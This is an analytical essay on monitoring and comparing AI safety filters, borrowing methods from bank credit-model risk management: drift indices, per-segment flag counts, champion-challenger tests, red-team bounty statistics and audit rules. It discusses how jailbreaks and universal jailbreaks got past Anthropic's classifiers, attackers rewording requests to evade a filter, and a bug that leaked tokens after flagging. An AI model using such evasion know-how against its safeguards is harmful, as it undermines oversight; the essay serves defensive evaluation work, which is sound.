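The index can also detect changes in the inputs that have nothing to do with users' intentions. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats people with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. If a new lender checks everyone's records for a marketing campaign, everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier. A filter could have the same problem if a large business customer added a long safety notice to every prompt and the notice contained words the filter associates with danger.

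Changes in different inputs can cancel out in the score. In another of the review's simulations, customers had fewer credit enquiries but more cards with other lenders. PSI was 0.095 for enquiries and 0.20 for cards, but only 0.019 for the bands of predicted default risk. A filter's operator should therefore also monitor simple facts about its traffic, such as the length and language of exchanges and the share that include files.

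These checks will usually detect a large new group of users, but they may miss a small one, even if the filter performs very badly on it. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested a chemical weapons filter on two sets of harmless chemistry questions. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from MMLU, a general exam-style test, and 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder one. In ordinary chats about chemistry, it blocked an extra 3.4%.

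Suppose a university chemistry department starts sending the example filter 1,000 questions a day as hard as those in GPQA. At the 2025 rate, the filter wrongly flags about 260 of them. The flag count rises by more than 11 standard deviations, but PSI is only about 0.0001, even with a separate band for flags. The overall flag rate rises only from 0.05% to 0.08%, so a manager looking only at that rate might miss the problem. The researchers found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes when they caught the same share of attacks. Newer filters may therefore wrongly flag fewer chemists' questions, but an operator can only know this by measuring false positives for each group.

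### Counting flags by segment

The best daily alarm for the example filter is a count of flags in each segment of its traffic, such as a product, a language or a type of customer. Suppose science questions make up 2% of exchanges and produce 200 of the 500 daily flags. The table compares an ordinary day with a day when the filter flags 100 extra attacks disguised as science questions and a day when a new course doubles harmless science traffic.

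| | Ordinary day | Attack | New course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science exchanges | 20,000 | 20,100 | 40,000 |
| Science flags | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Share of science exchanges flagged | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Other flags | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| All flags | 500 | 600 | 700 |

The course raises the total more than the attack does, but only the attack raises the flag rate within the segment. The attack is also easier to detect there, because an increase of 100 flags is 7.1 standard deviations for the science flags and 4.5 for all flags.

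These calculations assume that flags are independent. In practice, one persistent user can cause dozens, and traffic differs between weekdays and weekends. If the daily total normally varied by 50 instead of 22, an extra 100 flags would be only two standard deviations. The operator should estimate the normal variation from past days and adjust for day of the week and traffic volume. It should also add up flags over longer periods. An attack that produces 20 extra flags a day is hard to distinguish from normal daily variation, but over 30 days it produces 600, nearly five standard deviations if flags are independent.

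After an alarm, the operator has to find the cause. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) suggests an order of checks for scorecards whose KS statistic has fallen, and most of it would work for a jump in flags. Wang first checks whether chance could explain the change, then reweights the old data to today's mix of products to see how much of the fall remains. Wang then does the same for the model's inputs, and treats only what is still unexplained as a sign that the model itself has deteriorated. Wang recommends separate monitoring for products that didn't exist in the earlier period, because they have no benchmark. The chemistry department should similarly get its own segment from the first day.

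A flag count can't show whether the extra flags come from attackers or from chemists, so someone has to read a sample. Reading 50 flags at two minutes each takes less than two hours and is usually enough to tell.

Daily checks need wider limits than a single test, because a 5% false alarm rate per day means a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. Ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee when someone checks them repeatedly, according to the documentation for glide-py, an open-source monitoring library. The library builds intervals that stay valid however often the operator checks them.

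glide-py's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates an automatic judge that reads weekly batches of conversations while people review a random sample of each batch. Combining the two sets of judgements detects drift faster with the same limit on false alarms. For a safety filter, this would work best on flagged exchanges, where harmful cases are common enough for people to find. A sudden drop in the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful would show that the filter had started to block a new group of harmless users.

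*Sequential harmful shift detection without labels* describes a test that uses estimated errors to raise an alarm only for shifts that make a model perform worse, so the homework helper should not trigger it. But the test needs good estimates, and an operator has little basis for estimating how often its filter misses a kind of attack nobody has seen before.

### Replaying a fixed test set

Live traffic changes every day, so the operator can't easily tell whether a shift comes from the users or from the filter. The operator can separate the two by running the same stored exchanges through the filter daily. Sahoo and colleagues likewise argue that only labelled test data, run at every model update, can reliably reveal the failures they describe.

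Suppose the set contains 1,000 known attacks, and the filter catches 900 of them one day and 870 the next. If each day's attacks were a new random sample, a difference of 30 would be only 2.2 standard deviations and might be chance. But the same 1,000 attacks are used each day, so at least 30 that the filter caught on the first day got through on the second, which means something in the system has changed.

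The set should also include harmless exchanges from each important group of users, such as chemistry students and security researchers. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, 10,000 harmless exchanges would produce only five flags, too few to reveal a modest change. The operator can learn more by comparing each exchange's score with its score the day before. If an update has raised most scores slightly, the operator will easily see it, even when none has crossed the threshold.

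Some of the tests should go through the whole service, not just the classifier. During red-teaming of an early version of their filter, Sharma and colleagues received one report that looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens before the response stopped. The scores were normal, so neither PSI nor a flag count would have revealed the fault. An automated test that sends known harmful requests through the service and records the responses could have found it.

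A fixed set can only test for attacks that someone has already found. The operator should add new attacks as audits and red-teamers discover them, but report results for the old and new cases separately, so that a change in the set doesn't look like a change in the filter. It should also keep the set out of the filter's training data, or the filter could do well on these exchanges while getting worse on similar ones.

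## Can champion-challenger testing show which filter is better?

An operator whose safety filter seems to be getting worse can test a replacement as lenders do, by comparing a challenger with the champion, the model that now makes the decisions. Such a test can show within days which filter turns away fewer users. It gives much weaker evidence about which stops more attacks, because harmful exchanges are rare and nobody has yet tried to get past the challenger.

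### How lenders run the test

In the usual arrangement, according to the OCC, a bank's existing practice is the champion, and the bank tries one or more modified versions, called challengers, on smaller portions of its portfolio. After several months, a challenger that performs well may get more customers or replace the champion. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* recommends giving each challenger less than 10% of cases and changing only one thing at a time. A bank might test new credit limits on 10% of its customers and a new way of collecting debts on another 10%, and leave the remaining 80% with the champion.

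Lenders should assign applicants to the challenger at random, because branch staff might send it the safer customers and make it look better than it is. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes a trial by a digital lender in Nigeria, which randomly picked 8% of its new applicants (46,937 people). The lender approved half of them whatever their credit score, and the other half only if they passed its threshold. Apart from chance, the two groups differed only in the approval rule, so the lender could measure the rule's effect. It could also see how applicants it would normally have rejected repaid their loans, which reject inference can only estimate.

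The lender should fix the outcome window and the promotion rule before the test starts. For example, it might promote the challenger if, after 12 months and at the same approval rate, its borrowers default significantly less often. The approval rate has to match because a new model changes how many people pass. According to *MLOps and Production Deployment for Credit Models*, a textbook chapter, replacing a model without moving the cut-off typically changes the approval rate by one to three percentage points. Similarly, candidate filters should be compared at the same false positive rate.

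### Live tests, shadow deployments and replays

Lenders use the name "champion-challenger" for tests that produce quite different evidence:

| Test | Which model decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Live test | The challenger, for a random share of cases | A bad challenger does real damage |
| Shadow deployment | The champion, while the challenger's scores go into a log | Nobody reacts to the challenger |
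| Offline comparison | Neither, since both score stored cases | The cases are old, and someone chose them |

*PDx* (2025), a forecasting system for digital lending, calls its method champion-challenger, but it compares models offline. Each month it retrains the candidates, scores them and the current champion on the most recent loans held back for testing, and makes the best one the new champion. *The Challenger* (2025) also uses past loans, 705,302 from the platform Lending Club, to work out when a lender should switch to a model that uses additional data. The best time to switch depended on the costs and on how quickly each model improved with more data. Evaluating the models repeatedly gave much better results than testing them once, and came close to what a lender with perfect foresight would have achieved.

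The textbook chapter reports that regulated lenders usually test new scorecards in shadow, often for 90 days or one full outcome window. It calls shadow testing the most informative method because both models score the same applicants and can be compared against the same outcomes. But this comparison works only for applicants the champion accepted, since the others get no loan to repay. A filter's operator doesn't have this gap, because reviewers can read an exchange whichever filter flagged it.

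In a live test of filters, the operator should assign whole accounts to the challenger, not single exchanges. Suppose the challenger has a weakness and handles a random 10% of exchanges. Someone who sends the same request 20 times has an 88% chance of reaching the challenger at least once. If the operator assigns by account, that person needs another account for each new chance.

A live test also exposes the public to the challenger's mistakes, which can do far more damage than a few bad loans. The operator can reduce this risk by running both filters on the test accounts and blocking any exchange that either one flags. This setup shows how users react to the challenger's blocks, but not what would happen if the challenger ran alone.

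### How much traffic a test needs

Two settings determine the size of a test. A significance level of 5% means that two equally good filters will appear different in one test out of 20. A power of 80% means that the test will detect a real difference of the stated size four times out of five. With these settings, each group needs approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

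Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the two settings.

| Difference to detect | Cases needed per group | Traffic needed per group in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate of 5% or 4% | 6,700 loans | – |
| Flag rate of 0.05% or 0.04% | 706,000 exchanges | 706,000 exchanges |
| Recall of 80% or 90% | 200 harmful exchanges | 2 million exchanges |
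| Recall of 90% or 95% | 430 harmful exchanges | 4.3 million exchanges |
| Recall of 99% or 99.5% | 4,700 harmful exchanges | 47 million exchanges |

The example filter sees a million exchanges a day, so an even split would settle the flag rate in a day and a half. If the challenger gets only 10% of the traffic, the test takes about four days. (It takes longer if a few persistent users cause many of the flags.)

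The last three rows assume that someone identifies every harmful exchange the filters miss. Reading two million exchanges at two minutes each would take about 67,000 hours, and the operator would have to do this for both groups. It could instead run 200 known harmful exchanges through each filter in an afternoon, but the result would depend on where those exchanges came from.

Published rules of thumb can't replace this calculation. The textbook chapter suggests starting a new model on 1% of traffic and claims that 1,000 decisions a day can reveal a change of half a percentage point in the approval rate. If a lender approves about half of its applicants, 1,000 decisions can reliably reveal only changes of more than four percentage points.

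### Reading only the disagreements

Shadow deployment needs far less traffic than a test on two separate groups because both filters score the same exchanges, and only the ones they disagree about affect the comparison. Suppose the champion flags 500 exchanges in a day and the challenger flags 400, including 350 that the champion also flags. Then the champion alone flags 150 and the challenger alone flags 50. With that much overlap, about 160,000 exchanges are enough to detect the difference in flag rates, compared with 1.4 million for two separate groups.

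Lenders call the cases on which two models would decide differently the "swap set". FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter first issued in 2007 for examiners of US banks, warns that a difference between two models doesn't show that either is wrong. Someone has to look at the cases. Here that means reading 200 exchanges a day, which takes less than seven hours:

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
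|---|---|---|---|
| Only the champion flags | 12 | 138 | 150 |
| Only the challenger flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |

In this invented result, the challenger catches eight more harmful exchanges a day and wrongly flags 108 fewer harmless ones. The operator can calculate these differences without knowing how many harmful exchanges both filters miss, because those misses don't affect the comparison. The gap between 20 and 12 could be chance in one day's data, but about four days at this rate would give the test 80% power.

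Comparing filters is harder when they score an answer as the model writes it. If the champion cuts off an answer, the challenger never scores the rest, though it might have flagged the answer a few sentences later. The log then records a catch only for the champion. The operator can correct for this by completing a sample of the blocked answers offline so the challenger can score them.

A bigger problem is that the attackers in this traffic adapt to the champion but not to the challenger. They reword a request until the champion lets it through, so the harmful exchanges the champion misses include many worded to get past it.

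### Why replaying old attacks favours the newcomer

The same bias is stronger when the operator replays attacks the champion is known to have missed. Suppose two filters each stop 99% of attack methods but mostly miss different ones. Red-teamers try 10,000 methods against the champion and find 100 that work. The operator replays those 100 against the challenger, which stops 99 of them. The challenger appears nearly perfect and the champion useless, but if red-teamers tried 10,000 new methods against the challenger, about 100 would also work.

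The OCC similarly requires a bank that compares two scorecards to use a sample that neither was developed on. An operator comparing two filters also needs attacks that nobody developed against either one. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never gone into the training data. That avoids testing a classifier on its own training examples, but the red-teamers had still aimed their attacks at particular systems. The researchers warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to filters that do well on a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular red-teaming by people.

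If the operator has red-teamed both filters, it can test each one on the attacks that got past the other. If each filter stops nearly all of those attacks, the two have different weaknesses. This is little evidence of which is stronger, but it is a good reason to consider using both.

### Four filters from one company

The 0.05% flag rate in the running example comes from Anthropic's shadow deployment, which ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues compare the filter with three earlier systems and combine the traffic figures with red-teaming results. They count an attack as a serious vulnerability if it gets answers to at least six of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

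| System | Protected model | Computing cost | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

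Nobody assigned users or red-teamers to the four systems at random, so this comparison is not a true champion-challenger test. The systems protected different models at different times. The production system's refusal rate comes from the month in shadow, while the paper's comparison measures refusals in the first week after deployment. If more chemists used Sonnet 4.5 than Opus 4, the newest filter would refuse more traffic even if it were no stricter.

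Cunningham and colleagues argue that changing the model matters little for the attack results, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. That is plausible, but strictness could matter too, since the production system flagged about 40% more traffic than the two-stage system, and a filter that flags more usually stops more attacks. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, though, because the oldest system refused the most traffic and had the most vulnerabilities per attempt.

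### What the red-team counts can prove

Red-teaming involves people who are trying to defeat the challenger, which a shadow deployment lacks, but the counts it produces are very small. The oldest system had 18.7 serious vulnerabilities per million attempts and the newest had 5.1, so the newest appears nearly four times as hard to beat. An exact test shows how easily chance could produce this gap.

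The two systems together faced 893,000 attempts, and 22% of those were against the newest. If the systems were equally robust, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of being in the newest. The chance that it would have at most one is:

0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15

So two equally robust systems would produce a result at least this favourable to the newest about 15% of the time. Most statisticians would want that figure to be below 5%. For the drop from 13 vulnerabilities to two when the exchange classifier was introduced, the figure is about 25%, so that evidence is even weaker. If the true rates were 18.7 and 5.1 per million, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about a million attempts against each system, five times as many as the newest received.

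The evidence is stronger if we pool the three newer systems, which all judge the response together with the prompt. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and the same test gives about 4.5%. But we chose that grouping after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than a comparison planned in advance.

These calculations also treat attempts as independent and equally skilled. In reality, one red-teamer may send thousands of variations on one idea. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rules for the last two systems:

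- They replaced four of the eight target questions and gave participants the old ones, with the grading criteria, for practice.
- They raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted more of the money towards attacks that work on every question.
- Participants no longer used up credits when they sent requests.

Practice questions and larger rewards should make each attempt more dangerous. Free requests may have the opposite effect, because people can send more careless ones, which lowers the rate per attempt. The number of attempts also depends on the filter. The researchers counted only users who had more than 5% of their requests refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else, and a stricter filter will put more users above that threshold.

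Other details of the successful attacks add some support for the newer systems. Four attacks on the oldest system were universal, meaning that they got it to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The red-teamers estimated that these took 27 hours to develop on average. The exchange classifier had one universal attack, which took 100 hours, and the last two systems had none within the bounty programme. Universal attacks are the most dangerous kind, so the drop from four to none matters more than it would seem from the total count, although it rests on even smaller numbers.

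The time to the first success is less informative. The production system's only serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, while every other system had at least one that took less time. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to beat.

Who attacks a filter may matter more than how often it is attacked. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. These jailbreaks are not among the five vulnerabilities found in 569,000 attempts, so an operator relying on the bounty programme alone would have concluded that no universal jailbreak was known.

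The results also depend on which version the red-teamers attack. In the first study of these classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks, and none found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more. But the red-teamers attacked a prototype that refused far more requests than later versions. The evidence for the more practical filter that followed came from automated tests.

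A fairer comparison would run both filters on the same model at the same time, set them to the same false positive rate, and randomly assign red-teamers to one or the other without telling them which. The operator could then count the people who defeat each filter instead of the attempts that succeed. If half of the red-teamers defeat the champion within 40 hours and only a fifth defeat the challenger, 36 people per filter would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power. Recruiting 72 people is a large project, but Sharma and colleagues invited more than five times that many.

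### Replace the champion, or keep both?

A lender can combine the champion and the challenger instead of replacing one with the other. The OCC gives an example with 2,500 borrowers, spread evenly over 25 combinations of two credit scores. If the bank accepts 1,500 of them using only its own score, 86 (5.7%) become delinquent. If it uses both scores to choose the best 15 combinations, it still accepts 1,500, but only 76 (5.1%) become delinquent.

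Filters can gain much more from this, provided that they make different mistakes. Take two filters like the earlier one with a Gini of 0.98, which catches 50% of harmful exchanges at a false positive rate of 0.05%. If the operator averages their scores and keeps the same false positive rate, recall depends on the correlation between the two filters' errors:

| Correlation between errors | Recall of the average |
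|---|---|
| 1 (identical errors) | 50% |
| 0.8 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0 (independent errors) | 91% |

(The calculation assumes bell curves. Averaging multiplies the distance d′ between the harmful and harmless means by √(2 ÷ (1 + correlation)).)

Cunningham and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. A probe combined with a small external classifier let through fewer attacks than two external classifiers combined, and the two external classifiers made more similar mistakes. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used for testing, which slightly inflates the results, but a plain average of the probe and the small classifier did nearly as well as the weighted combination.

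An operator could also block whenever either filter flags an exchange. To keep the combined false positive rate at 0.05%, the operator would have to set each filter's rate to about 0.025%, at which each catches 42% of harmful exchanges. Together, they would catch 67% if their misses were independent, well below the 91% for averaging. However, an attacker who finds a way to make one score extremely low can pull the average under the threshold, even if the other filter's score is very high. To guard against this, an operator could average the scores and also block whenever either one is very high.

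Keeping the old filter also protects against old attacks, which can come back, as they did in Dalvi and colleagues' spam simulation. A retired champion running in shadow would at least detect them, and there is little reason to switch off a filter that takes as little compute as a probe.

Each extra filter adds work, because someone has to maintain it, reset its threshold when the protected model changes, and find out which filter caused a false alarm. If two filters share their training data and most of their mistakes, the second may not be worth the extra work. The operator can check this by counting the harmful exchanges in the swap set that only the challenger catches when the pair together stays within the false positive budget. If that number is close to zero, the operator should keep whichever filter is cheaper or bothers fewer users. If it is large, the next round of red-teaming should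 target the combination, since an attack that defeats each filter separately may still fail against both at once.

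## Do banks' rules for checking models carry over?

The team that built a challenger model is a poor judge of whether it should replace the champion, so US bank supervisors advise banks on who should check a model, when to check it, and what records to keep. Their advice on independent review and record-keeping applies to safety filters almost unchanged, but the parts that depend on known outcomes, or on having months to review a model, fit less well.

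### What supervisors ask for

The current text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026). The Fed issued it jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the two other main federal bank supervisors.

Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means that objective experts criticise a model and get it changed where necessary. They need to understand the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank for others to act on what they say. A junior analyst who finds a flaw in a scorecard the head of lending favours may lack only the standing, but will probably still fail to get it fixed.

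A bank normally validates a model before first using it. Reviewers start with its conceptual soundness, which covers its design, assumptions, data and the developers' tests. With Poretschkin's scorecard, they might have asked why the lowest income bin was safer than the next one up. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's outputs with what happened. If it predicted five defaults, for example, they check how many occurred. In ongoing monitoring, the bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when its products, customers or markets change.

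Banks also commonly keep an inventory of their models and document how each one works. They should validate the models they buy too, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. How thorough this work has to be depends on what the bank uses the model for and how much business relies on it.

### The change of April 2026

SR 26-2 came out on 17 April 2026 and replaced guidance from 2011. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, so scorecards now fall under the general guidance.

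The new guidance is shorter and much less specific. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the old version was meant mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets, while the new one is aimed at those with over $30 billion. The new guidance isn't enforceable and says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote says supervisors may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

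Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI models remain in scope. The guidance would probably cover a bank's safety filter if the filter were a linear probe, which is an ordinary statistical classifier. It might not cover a filter that uses a language model to write out a verdict, and it wouldn't cover the chatbot that either filter protects. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the excluded systems still fall under banks' general duty to manage risk. By June, supervisors had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

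In April the three agencies also promised to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. In an earlier request, described in Mayer Brown's *RFI on Financial Institutions' Use of AI* (2021), regulators asked how banks validate and monitor AI that updates itself, and filter operators need an answer to much the same question.

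On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that monitoring could cover rare but seriously harmful events as well as average performance, and suggests adapting the scope, frequency and independence of checks to how fast a system changes. The framework places no new requirements on banks, but both ideas suit a safety filter.

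### Checks that need no outcomes

Banks' requirement for effective challenge, meaning review by people with the expertise, independence and authority to get a model changed, carries over directly. Most of the published evidence on Anthropic's filters comes from its own researchers, although outsiders carried out many of the attacks. Red-teamers have the expertise and usually the independence, but they can't make a company act on what they find. Someone else needs the authority to stop a release, and that person should be outside both the team that built the filter and the product team that hears complaints about false alarms.

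Such a reviewer can do a lot without labelled exchanges. She could ask why the filter with a Gini of 0.98 has a false positive budget of 0.05%, when that budget implies a miss is only 45 times as bad as a false alarm. She could also check the design for gaps. That might have revealed that Anthropic's separate prompt and response classifiers would miss riddles, though the weakness is easier to see in hindsight.

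SR 26-2 puts less weight on independence than the 2011 guidance did. It says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure. Orrick contrasts this with the 2011 guidance, which dealt in detail with separate reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers. A filter's operator would do better to follow the 2011 guidance, because operators have less reason than banks to look hard for flaws. A bank that validates a scorecard badly loses its own money, whereas most of the damage from a missed weapons request falls on people other than the operator.

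An inventory is equally easy to adopt. An entry for a filter might look like this (the details are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filter | Chemical weapons filter, version 12 |
| Input | Activations of the company's main model, release 3 |
| Threshold | 0.8, set in October on 100,000 harmless exchanges |
| Intended use | Chat in English; not tested on agents |
| Shared training data | Biology filter, version 7 |
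| Known weakness | Catches 60% of attacks written as riddles |
| Last independent review | September |

The input line would help prevent the jump in false alarms that Shire and Kim found after some model updates. Before release 4 goes live, the team can look up every filter that reads release 3 and reset its threshold. The line on intended use matters if a product team wants to use the same filter for an agent, because SR 26-2 recommends extra analysis before a bank uses a model for something new. Under the guidance, banks should also consider whether several models could fail together because they rely on the same data. If the chemistry and biology filters share training data, one new jailbreak may well get past both.

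The list of a filter's known weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker, so the operator should restrict access to it more tightly than a lender would restrict a similar list for a scorecard.

SR 26-2 suggests that a bank can measure its exposure to a model by portfolio size. If AI developers used the share of traffic flagged to decide which filters to review most thoroughly, a weapons filter would look unimportant. The OCC's November framework instead proposes ranking systems by the consequences of failure. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a probe that guards against biological weapons should get the strictest review even if it takes little compute.

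A company that buys a filter can't inspect everything, and the vendor has good reason to keep details secret, since attackers could use them. The buyer can still test the filter on its own traffic. Suppose a vendor advertises a false positive rate of 0.05%, and a chemical supplier runs 10,000 of its own harmless exchanges through the filter. If the filter flags 60, the supplier's false positive rate is about 0.6%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.45% to 0.75%. The advertised rate is far too low for this buyer, though it may be accurate for the vendor's average customer.

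Some of the material the agencies cut in April would also help a filter team. Orrick's list includes early warning metrics, analysis of overrides and checks that the code does what it should. A code check might have caught the software error that let text through after Anthropic's early filter flagged it.

### Missing outcomes and urgent patches

Outcomes analysis transfers only in part, because the operator has labels for the exchanges the filter flagged but not for the harmful ones it missed. A validator who relied on the available labels could approve a very weak filter. If a filter flags ten exchanges a day and nine are harmful, its precision is 90%, but it misses 91 of the 100 harmful exchanges in the running example. SR 26-2 allows other evidence, because it says the approach depends partly on what data exist. For a filter, that evidence would come from random audits, replayed attacks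 and new red-teaming.

Speed is a bigger conflict. Suppose attackers start using a new jailbreak that gets 20 harmful exchanges a day past the filter, and the team writes a patch within hours. If independent validation takes 30 days, another 600 harmful exchanges get through. If the patch goes live at once, it may be crude. If it doubled the false positive rate to 0.1%, it would block about 500 more harmless exchanges a day until someone improved it.

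The guidance has an exception for such cases. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it pays closer attention to the model's limitations, tells the people affected about them and adds suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

An operator could apply this by running the patch as an extra check alongside the existing filter. The operator would first run a stored set of harmless exchanges through the patch, which takes minutes, and then count its flags every hour. The patch could expire after two weeks unless independent reviewers approve it.

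Because this patch only adds blocks, it can't let through anything the old filter would have stopped. Its main risk is false alarms, which show up quickly. A change that loosens a filter, such as Anthropic's August update to its biology safeguards, risks letting harmful content through, and those misses may stay hidden for months. That kind of change should wait for a full validation, even when users are complaining.

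Banks face a similar problem with the systems they use to detect money laundering, because launderers also change their methods. A 2021 joint statement clarified that banks had some flexibility to update these systems quickly. Orrick notes that the agencies withdrew the statement in April without replacing it.

### What AI developers have to do

AI developers are subject to state laws instead. California and New York require large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that California's law has been in force since January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These reports provide some data on outcomes, but they cover only harm that somebody notices.

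Neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois will require one every year from 2028. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (Cooley, 2026).

The Illinois rules resemble the older, stricter idea of effective challenge. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the developer can't make payment depend on the results, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer must also give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according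 to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Two law firms describe the purpose of the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act and whether its internal compliance controls work. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds closer to testing the filter itself. Under Skadden's narrower description, a developer could pass even if its filter missed most attacks, as long as it had followed its own framework.

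A yearly audit is also infrequent for a filter that changes this often. Anthropic, for instance, revised Fable 5's biology filter within three months of launch. An auditor who examined only one version would learn little about the others used that year, so the most useful document may be the log of changes, with the tests the developer ran before each one.

Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also test some models before release. They have the expertise and independence for effective challenge, but the UK institute has no legal power to stop a release, so its influence depends on whether the developer listens.

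### Better safety or more paperwork?

Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, writes in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools for making sure banks' AI systems operate safely, and he argues for building on them. Cooley sees the Illinois law as a significant change from self-reported compliance and thinks outside verification may be the next phase of AI regulation. The case for outside verification is particularly strong for filters, because outsiders can't tell a good filter from a bad one if a company reports only its flag rate.

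Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argues in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026) that supervisors stretched the 2011 guidance beyond its original purpose, and that fast-changing AI may need a different approach. Orrick reports that the guidance led banks to spend heavily on periodic validation, documentation standards and organisational structures, and that the industry thought supervisors applied it too rigidly. In 2025, the OCC had to clarify that its guidance didn't require community banks to validate models every year.

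Bowman gives no figures for what validation cost or how many failures it prevented, so her speech doesn't show that the old rules did more harm than good. The worry about paperwork is still reasonable, because an AI company could keep perfect records for a filter that a new jailbreak defeats every time. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* says banks must manage the risks of generative AI whether or not regulators give guidance, but also warns that the use of AI against adversaries has developed faster than traditional governance.

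Whether a developer can pass an audit with paperwork alone depends largely on what it has promised. If the developer states in its framework only that it "regularly red-teams" its filter, an auditor can confirm this from invoices and meeting notes. If it instead promises that the filter will catch at least 90% of 1,000 attacks its builders have never seen, at a false positive rate of 0.05%, the auditor can rerun the test. A filter with a true recall of 85% would almost certainly fail, whereas with only 100 attacks it would pass about one time in ten. An outside team would also have to write new attacks for each audit, or the developer could eventually train its filter to pass.
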